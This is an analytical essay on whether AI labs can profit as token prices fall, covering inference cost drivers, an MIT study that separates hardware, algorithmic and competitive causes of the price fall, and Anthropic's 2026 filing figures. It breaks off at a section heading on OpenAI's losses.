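In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) accepts that language models can speed up small tasks, but he calls their cost "inexcusable" after more than a trillion dollars of capital spending and tens of billions on training. He has made several versions of the financial case against the labs, and his critics have rebutted some more successfully than others.

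Zitron claimed that labs lose money on the typical customer, so growth only makes them run out of cash sooner. The newsletter Obsolete argued that financial data on OpenAI had disproved this, and that Zitron had then switched to arguing that training costs belong in the gross margin. It pointed out that a company that makes money on its average customer can grow its way to "recouping even very high fixed costs".

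Zitron also claimed that the cost of inference had gone up. The blogger David Crespo replied that customers were choosing to pay more per token for better models and to generate more tokens because that improved the results. Neither choice raises the price of work that earlier models could already do, as the price data in the previous section confirm. But Crespo agreed with Zitron that AI companies would be in serious trouble if they could not become profitable.

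Zitron's point about training is harder to dismiss. Obsolete is right that growth can pay off a fixed cost if the lab incurs it only once. But if the lab has to pay more to train each new model, gross profit has to stay ahead of that rising cost. This is the condition that *G*/*C* must exceed *g*. Counting training as part of gross margin is a confusing way to make the same point.

Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that a lab that stopped training new models would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margin because it would no longer have the best model. He argued that the quality of the alternatives limits what a lab can charge. If a rival sells a slightly worse model for $5 and customers think the lab's model is worth $3 more, the lab can charge at most $8, however much it spent on development. Once the rival catches up, the lab can charge at most $5. Amodei agreed that a lab that only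 served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. They disagree about whether the cost of keeping up will ever level off at an amount the labs can afford.

Kirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, explains why a lab's lead is hard to defend. Developers can switch models by changing one setting, and competitors can train their own models on a frontier model's outputs (distillation) for a fraction of what the original cost. Labs that cannot offer the cheapest models therefore "must continue to provide the best models". Philipp Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, adds that if the labs paused, open-weight models would catch up and offer the same abilities at much lower cost.

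The labs seem to worry about this too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the big American firms want to stop competing with one another and to be protected from Chinese rivals.

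### How long a model takes to pay back

The critics' case depends on how quickly a model's earnings fall and how soon another model replaces it. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion of gross profit in its first month. If gross profit then falls by a fraction *d* each month, the total after *n* months, in billions of dollars, is

(1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ)/*d*

| Monthly fall in gross profit | Total after 4 months | Total after 12 months | Most it can ever earn | Pays back in |
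|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.0 billion | $12.0 billion | No limit | Month 5 |
| 10% | $3.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $10.0 billion | Month 7 |
| 15% | $3.2 billion | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | Month 9 |
| 20% | $3.0 billion | $4.7 billion | $5.0 billion | Never |

At 20% a month, the total approaches $5 billion but never reaches it. A model can pay back its development cost only if *d* is smaller than its first month's gross profit divided by that cost, a ratio of one-fifth here.

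Even a slower decline causes a loss if the model has a short life. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months, and in that time none of the models in the table would have earned back $5 billion. With a 10% monthly fall, the shortfall is $1.6 billion. If the lab then released a successor with the same cost and earnings, it would lose another $1.6 billion over the next four months. So even if development spending levels off, as Amodei expects, and *g* equals 1, a lab still loses money if its models don't last long enough to earn back their cost.

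If the model is on sale for a full year with the same 10% decline, it earns 1.4 times its cost. The lab could then afford a successor costing up to $7.2 billion, but a successor ten times as expensive as the current model would cost $50 billion.

A price war can produce these declines through modest price cuts, because gross profit usually falls faster than price. At a gross margin of 50%, a 10% price cut reduces gross profit by 20% if sales and serving costs stay the same. A second 10% cut reduces it by a larger percentage because the margin is already thinner. Lower serving costs and higher sales can offset these losses. If profit per token fell 20% a month but the lab sold 25% more tokens each month, its gross profit would stay the same.

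In *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap*, Vaughn Cordle doubts that token sales will grow fast enough to offset falling prices. He cites a Goldman Sachs projection that token use will rise 24-fold by 2030, and calls the idea that cheaper tokens will increase sales enough to sustain revenue "a management narrative, not a law". If that growth took four years, use would rise about 2.2-fold a year, and revenue would shrink if the average price fell by more than 55% a year. The Silicon Data and Ramp indexes both fell at a faster rate, by about half in eight months or less. But part of that decline came from heavier use of cached tokens, which also adds to the number sold, so the danger is probably smaller than the indexes suggest.

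Sevilla and colleagues take a position between the labs and their critics. They describe frontier models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", because a lab has to recover its money before a rival or successor makes the model obsolete. But they point out that research for one model also helps with the next, so charging all of it to the first overstates what that model cost. They think labs could still become profitable, partly because customers have few sellers to choose from. A lab might also specialise, as Anthropic has in coding, or develop models that keep learning from a customer's work and so become harder to replace.

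Some critics go further and argue that the lowest prices don't cover the cost of serving. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calls the price war "subsidized, not won", with private lenders funding the gap. If this is right, the cheapest providers will have to raise prices when the lending stops, unless their costs fall first. Kirk's argument doesn't imply that prices will have to rise, because a lab can cover the cost of every token it sells and still fail if it cannot pay for the next model.

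### Low prices outlast the labs

If a lab fails for that reason, its customers may still keep their low prices. Dubach makes part of this case in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, which compares open-weight models to the mini-mills that transformed American steelmaking. These small plants melted scrap in electric furnaces. They started with cheap products such as rebar, the steel bars that reinforce concrete, and later moved to more valuable ones. Nucor, a mini-mill company, became the country's largest steelmaker.

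Dubach, following the management scholar Clayton Christensen, argues that the older steelmakers failed while making sensible decisions for their existing customers. OpenAI serves demanding companies with the most capable models available, and Anthropic is building trust with regulated industries. Dubach thinks these choices are right for the labs' present customers but may be "exactly the wrong moves for the next five years".

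Firms that host open-weight models have no development costs to recover, and if several host the same model, any firm that charges much more than its costs will lose customers to the others. The software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote that a lab like OpenAI has to pay for new models out of what it charges for inference, and that some developers were running coding agents on DeepSeek's service because its prices included a smaller profit margin.

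Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, also expects prices to stay low but disagrees with Dubach about the labs. He accepts that rival models are close substitutes and that competition pushes their price towards a falling cost of production. He also accepts that open-weight models can rank among the best. DeepSeek's R1 ranked second among the 105 models tracked by Epoch AI, and a week after its release Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion of market value in a day. But he argues that a lab can do well by staying ahead, even if each of its models soon becomes a commodity. He adds that companies have built enormous businesses on open standards such as email, which anyone can use for free.

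Prices may also stay low because some providers don't need to make much money from models. Google designs its own AI chips and earns most of its revenue from advertising, while Amazon and Microsoft have large cloud businesses that rent computing to the labs. These companies could sell access to models at a thin margin for years. Zaruko (2026), a small commentary site, suggests that the big cloud companies may be the only firms certain to win, whichever lab succeeds.

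But according to the same commentary, today's prices may be specific to a period of rapid growth, and products built on cheap tokens may not survive if sellers can raise prices again. This is a good objection to relying on rich companies to keep prices low. Google could afford to do so after its competitors had gone, but it would have little reason to. Customers are better protected when many firms can serve a good model, and open weights make that possible because any company with suitable chips can enter the market.

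Open weights offer less assurance about the prices of future models, because distillation lowers development costs only while there is a better model to learn from. The steel comparison has the same weakness, since mini-mills melted scrap that was mostly steel first made by the older mills. If the leading labs stopped training, open-weight developers would lose a cheap way to improve their models, and new abilities would probably arrive more slowly and take longer to get cheap.

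Kirk could therefore be right about the labs and Dubach about prices. Amodei could also be right about the labs while older abilities stay cheap, because he expects labs to earn their profits from the newest models. PitchBook's claim is the hardest to reconcile with lasting low prices, since no provider can indefinitely charge less than it costs to serve a model.

### Six questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions that company accounts, price data and research can help to answer.

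1. Has the cost of producing tokens fallen as fast as their price? If it has, providers can keep charging today's prices. If it hasn't, part of the price cut came out of their margins or their investors' money.
2. Do labs earn more from serving models than it costs them? If they do not, *G* is zero or negative, and no model can pay for itself however long it stays on sale.
3. How quickly is the cost of developing new models rising? Amodei's argument allows *g* to be high for a few years, but it eventually has to fall below *G*/*C*.
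4. How long can a better model command a higher price? In the $5 billion example, the answer decides whether the lab gets its money back in seven months or never.
5. Do customers spend more in total when tokens get cheaper? Altman is relying on revenue growing faster than training costs, while Cordle expects falling prices to outrun the growth in use.
6. Can labs meet their computing commitments if growth slows? Anthropic's commitments alone come to $895.4 billion, according to Rijo, and much of that will fall due before the company knows how large demand will be.

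## Whether the cost of producing tokens has fallen as fast as their price

A provider's cost per token is the hourly cost of its chips divided by the number of tokens they produce in an hour. If a server costs *h* dollars an hour, including power and space in a data centre, and produces *r* tokens a second, then

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000*h*/(3,600*r*)

A provider can lower its costs by paying less for chips, getting more tokens out of them, or serving a model that does the same job with fewer tokens. These savings can support low prices indefinitely, but a provider that cuts prices by accepting a smaller margin has to stop when the price reaches its cost.

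### What DeepSeek spent in one day

In early 2025 DeepSeek released figures that can be used to calculate the cost of producing tokens. They cover the 24 hours ending at noon Beijing time on February 28, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, or $16 an hour per server. A server generating output produced about 14,800 tokens a second, or 53 million an hour, at a cost of 30 cents per million. A server processing input handled about 73,700 tokens a second, at a cost of 6 cents per million.

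These speeds fit the rest of the data. The models processed 608 billion input tokens that day and generated 168 billion output tokens. At the stated speeds, output would have kept 131 servers busy around the clock and input 95, for a total of 226, which almost exactly matches the average of 226.75 that DeepSeek reported. The 6 cents understates the cost of fresh input, because 56.3% of the input came from the cache. If cache reads cost nothing, fresh input cost about 14 cents per million tokens, a little under half as much as output.

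The servers cost $87,072 for the day. At R1's list prices, the tokens would have brought in $562,027, a theoretical profit of 545% of cost, or a gross margin of 85%.

The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* also reports that DeepSeek's real revenue was much lower because V3 cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and paying customers got a discount at night. DeepSeek needed only about 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent on its chips. It used 278 servers at the busiest time of day and moved some to research and training at night. A provider that paid for all 278 around the clock and left the spare ones idle would have spent 23% more.

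Outsiders came close to DeepSeek's cost within months. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test using open-source software on 12 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each server produced 22,300 tokens a second, at a cost of 20 cents per million. The workload was lighter than DeepSeek's, because the prompts were 2,000 tokens long, while DeepSeek's models drew on an average of about 5,000 tokens of earlier text for each token they produced. With 4,000-token prompts and a simulation of one of DeepSeek's speed-ups, each server produced 17,400 tokens a second, or about 26 cents per million at the same rent. This is good evidence that other firms can serve an open-weight model about as cheaply as its developer.

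### Why serving more users lowers the cost

Chips have to fetch a model's parameters again for every output token, so memory bandwidth (the rate at which they can fetch data) limits how fast the model generates text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can fetch 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them all once takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 0.87 seconds.

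One fetch can serve many users. Each user adds only 0.5 milliseconds of data movement per answer, for the stored results of their own conversation, and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic if their prompt is 8,000 tokens long. The chips can fetch data and do arithmetic at the same time, so the time in milliseconds to answer *B* users is the longer of the two:

*t* = max(869 + 0.5*B*, 1.5*B*)

| Users at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per token, as a multiple of the lowest |
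|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 580 |
| 10 | 11,400 | 1,140 | 58 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 | 6 |
| 869 | 667,000 | 770 | 1 |
| 1,738 | 667,000 | 380 | 1 |

With one user, the arithmetic takes less than 0.2% of the time. Extra users add very little to the cost until there are about 869, when arithmetic takes as long as moving data. Beyond that point, adding users slows every answer without lowering the cost per token. Real racks are less efficient than this calculation assumes. After comparing its calculations with 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated that chips reach about 65% of their maximum arithmetic speed and 30% of their maximum bandwidth.

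Measurements show the same trade-off between cost and speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. With 1,536 requests at once, a rack produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five, the total was 804, or 161 for each user. If the hardware was the same in both tests, the cost per token was about 61 times lower in the larger test. But one user in ten in that test waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin, compared with a fifth of a second in the smaller test.

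SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost on a rack of newer GB300 chips at 6.3 cents per million tokens with about 1,200 users and 88 cents with about 26. A provider can therefore lower its cost per token by attracting more customers or making them wait longer, without any technical advance. A small firm hosting an open-weight model may not have enough users to match a large lab's cost.

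Long conversations make output more expensive because each user's stored results require more memory traffic and each new token requires more arithmetic. In Epoch AI's example with 25,000-token prompts, adding users beyond about 130 no longer lowers the cost. Epoch AI also estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, a 40-fold difference. That comparison assumes the chips process each prompt from scratch, but agents can avoid much of the extra cost by reusing cached text.

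### Newer chips and lower precision

Newer chips cost more per hour but usually produce enough extra tokens to make up for it. SemiAnalysis compares Nvidia's B200 with the older H200, running Kimi in the same four-bit number format on both. A large cloud company that owns the chips spends $1.73 an hour on a B200 and $1.22 on an H200. At 61 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost 41 cents on the B200 and 50 cents on the H200, a saving of 18%. At 77 tokens a second, the saving is about 9%.

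Changing the number format saves far more. A model's parameters are numbers, and a provider can round them to use fewer bits, which leaves less data to fetch. Some chips can also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* found that switching from INT4 to Nvidia's NVFP4 format cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.45 to 2.74 on the same B200 chip. Both formats use about four bits per parameter, so most of this gain comes from faster arithmetic. The B200 can multiply NVFP4 numbers directly but has to convert INT4 numbers first. Rounding can make a model slightly less accurate, which a speed test does not detect.

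Comparisons across several chip generations show larger savings. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million DeepSeek R1 tokens at 59 cents to $2.18 on the H100 and 8 to 11 cents on a GB200 rack, depending on how fast each user gets answers. The saving is 7- to 20-fold and is largest at high speeds, where the H100 can serve only about 16 users at once. On agent work with another open-weight model, Qwen3.5, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* found that the B300 with four-bit numbers gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100. SemiAnalysis attributes this to four years of hardware progress and the new format, so the average gain was about 1.9-fold a year.

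The cost of producing tokens also depends on how the chips are linked. The GB300 rack links 72 chips, while B300 servers link chips of the same design in groups of eight. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI estimates that each chip in the rack can do about 1.9 times as much agent work as one in a B300 server. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, advertises a cost per token up to 10 times lower on the GB300 rack than on the H200, but this is a best-case figure.

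### Models that need less work

Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few of these groups for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). It therefore does about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. The real saving in arithmetic is smaller, because a conventional model could be as good with fewer parameters.

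A mixture-of-experts design saves less memory traffic than arithmetic when there are many users. Each layer of DeepSeek's V3 picks 8 of 256 experts for a token, and different tokens need different experts. If the choices were random, a batch of 100 tokens would need about 96% of the experts, so the chips would have to fetch nearly the whole model. Each expert would also work on only one token in 32, so a provider needs many more users to keep its chips busy. DeepSeek dealt with this by spreading the experts over 144 chips and sending every user's tokens to the chips that held the experts they needed.

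Smaller attention caches reduce the other part of the memory traffic. To write each token, the model reads the stored results for every earlier token in the conversation. DeepSeek and Kimi models compress these results with a method called multi-head latent attention. Epoch AI estimates that this method roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic for each token written, but the trade is worthwhile because memory usually limits writing speed. In the example above, the compressed cache adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. If it were eight times larger, a batch of 869 users would take 4.3 seconds instead of 1.3, and each token would cost about 3.3 times as much.

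A lab can also distil a large model into a smaller one by training the small model on the large one's outputs. In an analysis that predates their paper *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out that arithmetic and memory traffic both rise in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses for each token. A model that uses a tenth as many parameters should therefore cost very roughly a tenth as much to run. The researchers list distillation among the causes of falling prices but do not estimate how much it contributed.

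Finally, a lab can train a reasoning model to reach the answer in fewer tokens, for example by rewarding long solutions less. This cuts the cost of an answer at least in proportion to the tokens saved, since a shorter answer also needs a smaller cache. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 cost customers about a third as much as o4-mini, despite its higher price per token. If OpenAI's cost per token rose by less than its price per token, its own costs fell by a larger factor.

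### Getting more from the same chips

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. When the predictions are right, the chips produce several tokens each time they fetch the main model's parameters. Epoch AI estimates a speedup of about threefold for generating output, but 1.6- to 2-fold overall because processing input gets no faster. The technique stops raising total output once a provider has enough users to keep the chips' arithmetic circuits busy, so its saving can't simply be multiplied by the saving from large batches.

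Many providers also have one server read the prompt and send the stored results to another, which writes the answer. When one server does both, each new prompt interrupts the answers it is already writing. The SGLang Team combined this separation with spreading the experts over many chips, and each server wrote up to 5.2 times as many tokens as in the team's conventional setup. The team attributed most of the improvement to batches four times as large, which were possible because each chip held fewer parameters. The gain from separation alone was probably much smaller.

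Separating the two jobs is not always best. Nexithon Technologies describes TaiChi, a research system that adjusts how far it separates them. TaiChi completed up to 40% more requests within set time limits than the better of two fixed arrangements, fully separate or fully combined. Combining the jobs worked better when users needed an answer to start quickly and could accept slower writing.

Agents benefit most from storing what the model has already read. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that agent work now dominates providers' traffic and that more than 95% of its input can come from the cache. Chips have too little fast memory to store every conversation, so a provider either keeps some on cheaper storage or processes them again. Nexithon Technologies reports a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which ran 512 simultaneous coding sessions on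 one eight-chip server. With only the chips' own memory, 60% of the text the server read was text it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage raised the output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA has an interest in that result, but a gain of that size is plausible because so much of the work was repetition.

Better software can lower costs without changing the model or chip. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company's AI system, Maxwell, optimised the software for serving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200 chips. The optimised software had three times the maximum throughput of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, so each token cost about a third as much at full load. Labs that already tune their own software would probably gain less.

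### How the MIT study separates the causes

These savings overlap too much to multiply together. *The Price of Progress*, by four MIT researchers, starts from prices instead and estimates how much of their fall came from hardware, algorithms and competition.

The researchers collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on three benchmarks. These were GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing software. Because they measured the cost of the whole test, a model with cheap tokens but very long answers did not look cheap. They then fitted this equation:

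log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂*t* + error

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which gives more weight to improvements near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ measures how much the logarithm of the cost changes each year for models with the same score. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

To find the effect of competition, *The Price of Progress* looks at open-weight models separately. Any firm can host them, so their prices should stay close to the cost of serving them. The paper therefore treats the fall in open-weight prices as a fall in cost, and attributes any faster fall in closed-model prices to shrinking margins. It then divides the open-weight figure by 1.43 to remove hardware progress, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. It calls the remainder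 algorithmic progress, which covers every technical gain outside hardware, including better training data and distillation.

The table shows the results of this method for the two benchmarks with enough data. The competition row compares all models with open-weight ones, which is close to the researchers' comparison of closed and open models.

| Annual fall in cost of the same score | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
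|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The first row is the product of the last three. On a logarithmic scale, falling costs account for about 91% of the price fall on GPQA Diamond and 63% on mathematics. The researchers put the overall fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and the contribution of algorithms at about 3-fold. They estimate a 4.7-fold fall for software repair, but with only 13 data points, the 90% confidence interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

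Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record took a larger model or more reasoning. These rates are rough, since only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. In the researchers' example, inference gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, they associate about half of the progress over time with higher spending on inference.

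### Where the separation is weak

The estimate of competition's effect is the least certain. On the mathematics problems, the 90% interval is 1.9- to 11.3-fold for open-weight models and 5.3- to 25.9-fold for all models. The ranges overlap so much that competition may have had little effect.

Open-weight prices are also an imperfect measure of cost. Hosts may have started with comfortable margins and lost them as more firms entered, or sold below cost to attract customers. In either case, costs would have fallen more slowly than the study suggests. Gundlach and colleagues chose the cheapest host of each model to limit such problems, but accepted a commenter's point that many hosts set prices with fast answers in mind. Their earlier analysis compared old and new open-weight models at mid-2025 prices, when all hosts were using current chips, so it required no separate estimate for hardware.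 It found that algorithms lowered costs by 3- to 12-fold a year, depending on the method.

The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. When the researchers included every open-weight model instead of only the most cost-effective ones, the annual fall on GPQA Diamond was 1.2-fold, less than their allowance for hardware. Customers who choose carefully have benefited from rapid progress, but a typical open-weight model has not become much cheaper for its ability.

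The allowance for hardware is probably too small, because it is based on arithmetic per dollar, while generating tokens depends mainly on memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to address this problem. The index compares how much inference chips can do, accounting for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. It rates a GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 on agent work, according to Nexithon Technologies, although the GB300 does only 2.5 times as much eight-bit arithmetic per second.

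Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to estimate that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These estimates imply that each unit of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The 4.6-fold growth does not mean that costs fell by the same factor, because much of it came from buying more chips.

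If the cost of arithmetic also fell 30% that year, hardware would have made agent work about 2.5 times cheaper. Replacing 1.43 with 2.5 would reduce algorithms' contribution from about 3-fold to just under 2-fold. The correction is rough because the MIT data cover an earlier period and short test questions, which depend less on memory than long agent sessions do. Using SemiAnalysis' 1.9-fold annual gain for Qwen3.5 instead would leave about 2.5-fold for algorithms.

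Hardware and algorithmic gains are sometimes hard to separate. The NVFP4 format changes how software stores numbers, but it saves so much only because new chips have circuits for it. The cost has fallen either way, but the distinction matters more for future prices, because better chips will keep making existing models cheaper to run even if labs stop training, while many of the algorithmic gains arrive only with new models.

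### How much of the price fall came from margins

Shrinking margins can explain only part of a very large price cut. A seller with a gross margin of *m* can cut its price by a factor of 1/(1 − *m*) before it reaches its cost, or 5-fold at a margin of 80% and 10-fold at 90%. The lowest price of a model that matches GPT-4's 2023 score on GPQA Diamond fell about 310-fold in 21 months. Even if OpenAI had begun with a 90% margin and the last seller sold at cost, costs would have had to fall 31-fold, or about 7-fold a year. The only other explanation is that the last seller charged less than its cost.

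Shrinking margins probably matter most for new abilities, whose prices fall fastest. Two years after a score is first reached, when most of the early premium should have gone, Roodman and Bye's rate of decline slows to 4.7-fold a year. Open-weight prices fall at almost the same rate in *The Price of Progress*. The match may be partly coincidence, since the same MIT study also found that prices for the lowest band of scores fell only 1.7-fold a year.

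The labs' price cuts in 2026 seem to reflect both lower costs and competition. OpenAI credited better inference and caching for GPT-6 Luna's low price, but competition was part of the reason for its 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna. That cut came within two months of the model's launch. A fivefold fall in the cost of serving the same model would be unusual in so short a time, so OpenAI was probably giving up some of its margin as well.

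Anthropic cut only the price of cache reads for Fable 5.1, and it may have been passing on a fall in the cost of serving them. Cheaper storage or better reuse of stored text would lower that cost specifically, and the test by WEKA and Nebius shows how large such gains can be. Anthropic may also have wanted to attract customers who run agents, since cache reads can make up more than half of their bill.

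Rising chip rents could slow further price cuts. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough measures of demand were growing about 10-fold. It expected a shortage to raise the price of frontier models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. If chip rents doubled, DeepSeek's 30 cents would become 60 cents. But if technical progress kept cutting costs 4.6-fold a year, it would offset the doubling in about five and a half months.

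## Whether labs earn more from serving models than it costs

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers. OpenAI has not published a comparable split. In the third quarter, it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue after paying for research and its other running costs, not counting share-based pay.

The evidence on Anthropic is firmer than the evidence on OpenAI, whose figures reached the public through journalists. Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares publicly. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26 and added third-quarter figures in an amendment a week later.

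### Anthropic's three quarters

The table's revenue and computing costs come from Sacra's *Anthropic*. The half-year results come from Parekh (2026), *AI*, and Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The first-quarter results are calculated by subtraction.

| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Computing | −3.39 | −5.56 | −9.86 |
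| Other expenses | −3.01 | −5.03 | −7.66 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |
| Compute efficiency | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter out of seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

Anthropic's compute efficiency, or revenue divided by total computing costs, was 2.08 in the second quarter ($11.56 billion over $5.56 billion) and 1.72 in the third ($16.96 billion over $9.86 billion). At the start of 2025 it was 0.40, meaning Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. Its quarterly revenue has since grown 45-fold and its computing costs about 10-fold.

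Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that the computing costs include training new models, so the ratio sets only a lower limit on the gross margin. If every chip had been serving customers, computing would have taken 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third, leaving gross margins of 52% and 42%. Some of the chips were training models, so the true margin should be higher, unless Anthropic has large serving costs other than computing.

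### Why the profit turned into a loss

Between the second quarter and the third, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion, its computing costs by $4.3 billion and its other expenses by $2.6 billion. The company attributed the higher costs to computing bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

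Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to the short-term computing, but without the donation charge the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter.

The computing costs matter more for later quarters. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, about half its $9.9 billion computing bill. If compute efficiency had stayed at 2.08, the bill would have been $8.2 billion. The short-term contracts could account for the whole $1.7 billion difference only if they cost about 50% more than long-term ones. Price cuts explain a little of the fall in efficiency, since adding back the $600 million in revenue Anthropic lost to them would raise efficiency only from 1.72 to 1.78. More computing for research may explain some of the rest.

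Computing costs rose by ten percentage points as a share of revenue, but the adjusted margin fell by only four points because other costs in the adjusted accounts, which leave out share-based pay and donations, grew more slowly than revenue.

Zitron argued in May that the second-quarter profit depended on a two-month discount on computing. At the full rate, he wrote in Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Anthropic's costs would again rise in step with its revenue. The third-quarter figures partly support this, because computing costs grew 78% and revenue only 47%. Each extra dollar of revenue came with 80 cents of extra computing costs, compared with 32 cents the quarter before. But he also doubted that Anthropic could have made its services profitable to run within six months, and the lower limits of 52% and 42% are strong evidence that it had.

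Anthropic's net losses are much larger than its operating losses and have almost nothing to do with serving models. Its net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because it had raised money with notes that convert into shares. Those notes became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

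### What the 85% margin leaves out

After the filing, Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, drew attention to a much higher figure. It matches the gross margin for the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, and

(16.28 − 2.4)/16.28 = 85%

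Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development. That can't be right as a figure for computing alone, because Anthropic's computing costs for every purpose came to $8.9 billion in those six months. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development expense, including staff. On that reading, the half-year accounts look like this:

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
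|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | −2.4 | 15% |
| Gross profit | 13.9 | 85% |
| Research and development | −9.7 | 60% |
| Sales, administration and other | −4.9 | 30% |
| Operating result | −0.7 | −4% |

The 85% gross margin therefore excludes sales, administration and the development of new models. Deducting all $9.7 billion, as Zitron would prefer, would still leave a margin of 26%, so in that half-year Anthropic's customers paid for both the models they were using and the work on the next ones.

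Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That was probably too low, because 52% of revenue remains even after subtracting the entire computing bill.

The speed of the improvement is harder to explain. Kahn says the cost of revenue rose 135% over the year, which implies that it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion and the gross margin only 12%. In one year, the cost of serving customers fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents.

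Technical progress could explain much of this. Open-weight prices suggest that the cost of a given ability falls about 4.6-fold a year, and Anthropic kept its prices high for its best models. DeepSeek calculated the same theoretical margin of 85% in February 2025, at far lower prices. But a company can also raise its gross margin by moving costs to another line of its accounts, and a sixfold fall is large enough that this may explain some of it. The limits of 52% and 42% are better evidence than the 85% because they do not depend on how Anthropic divides its computing between serving and research.

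### OpenAI's losses

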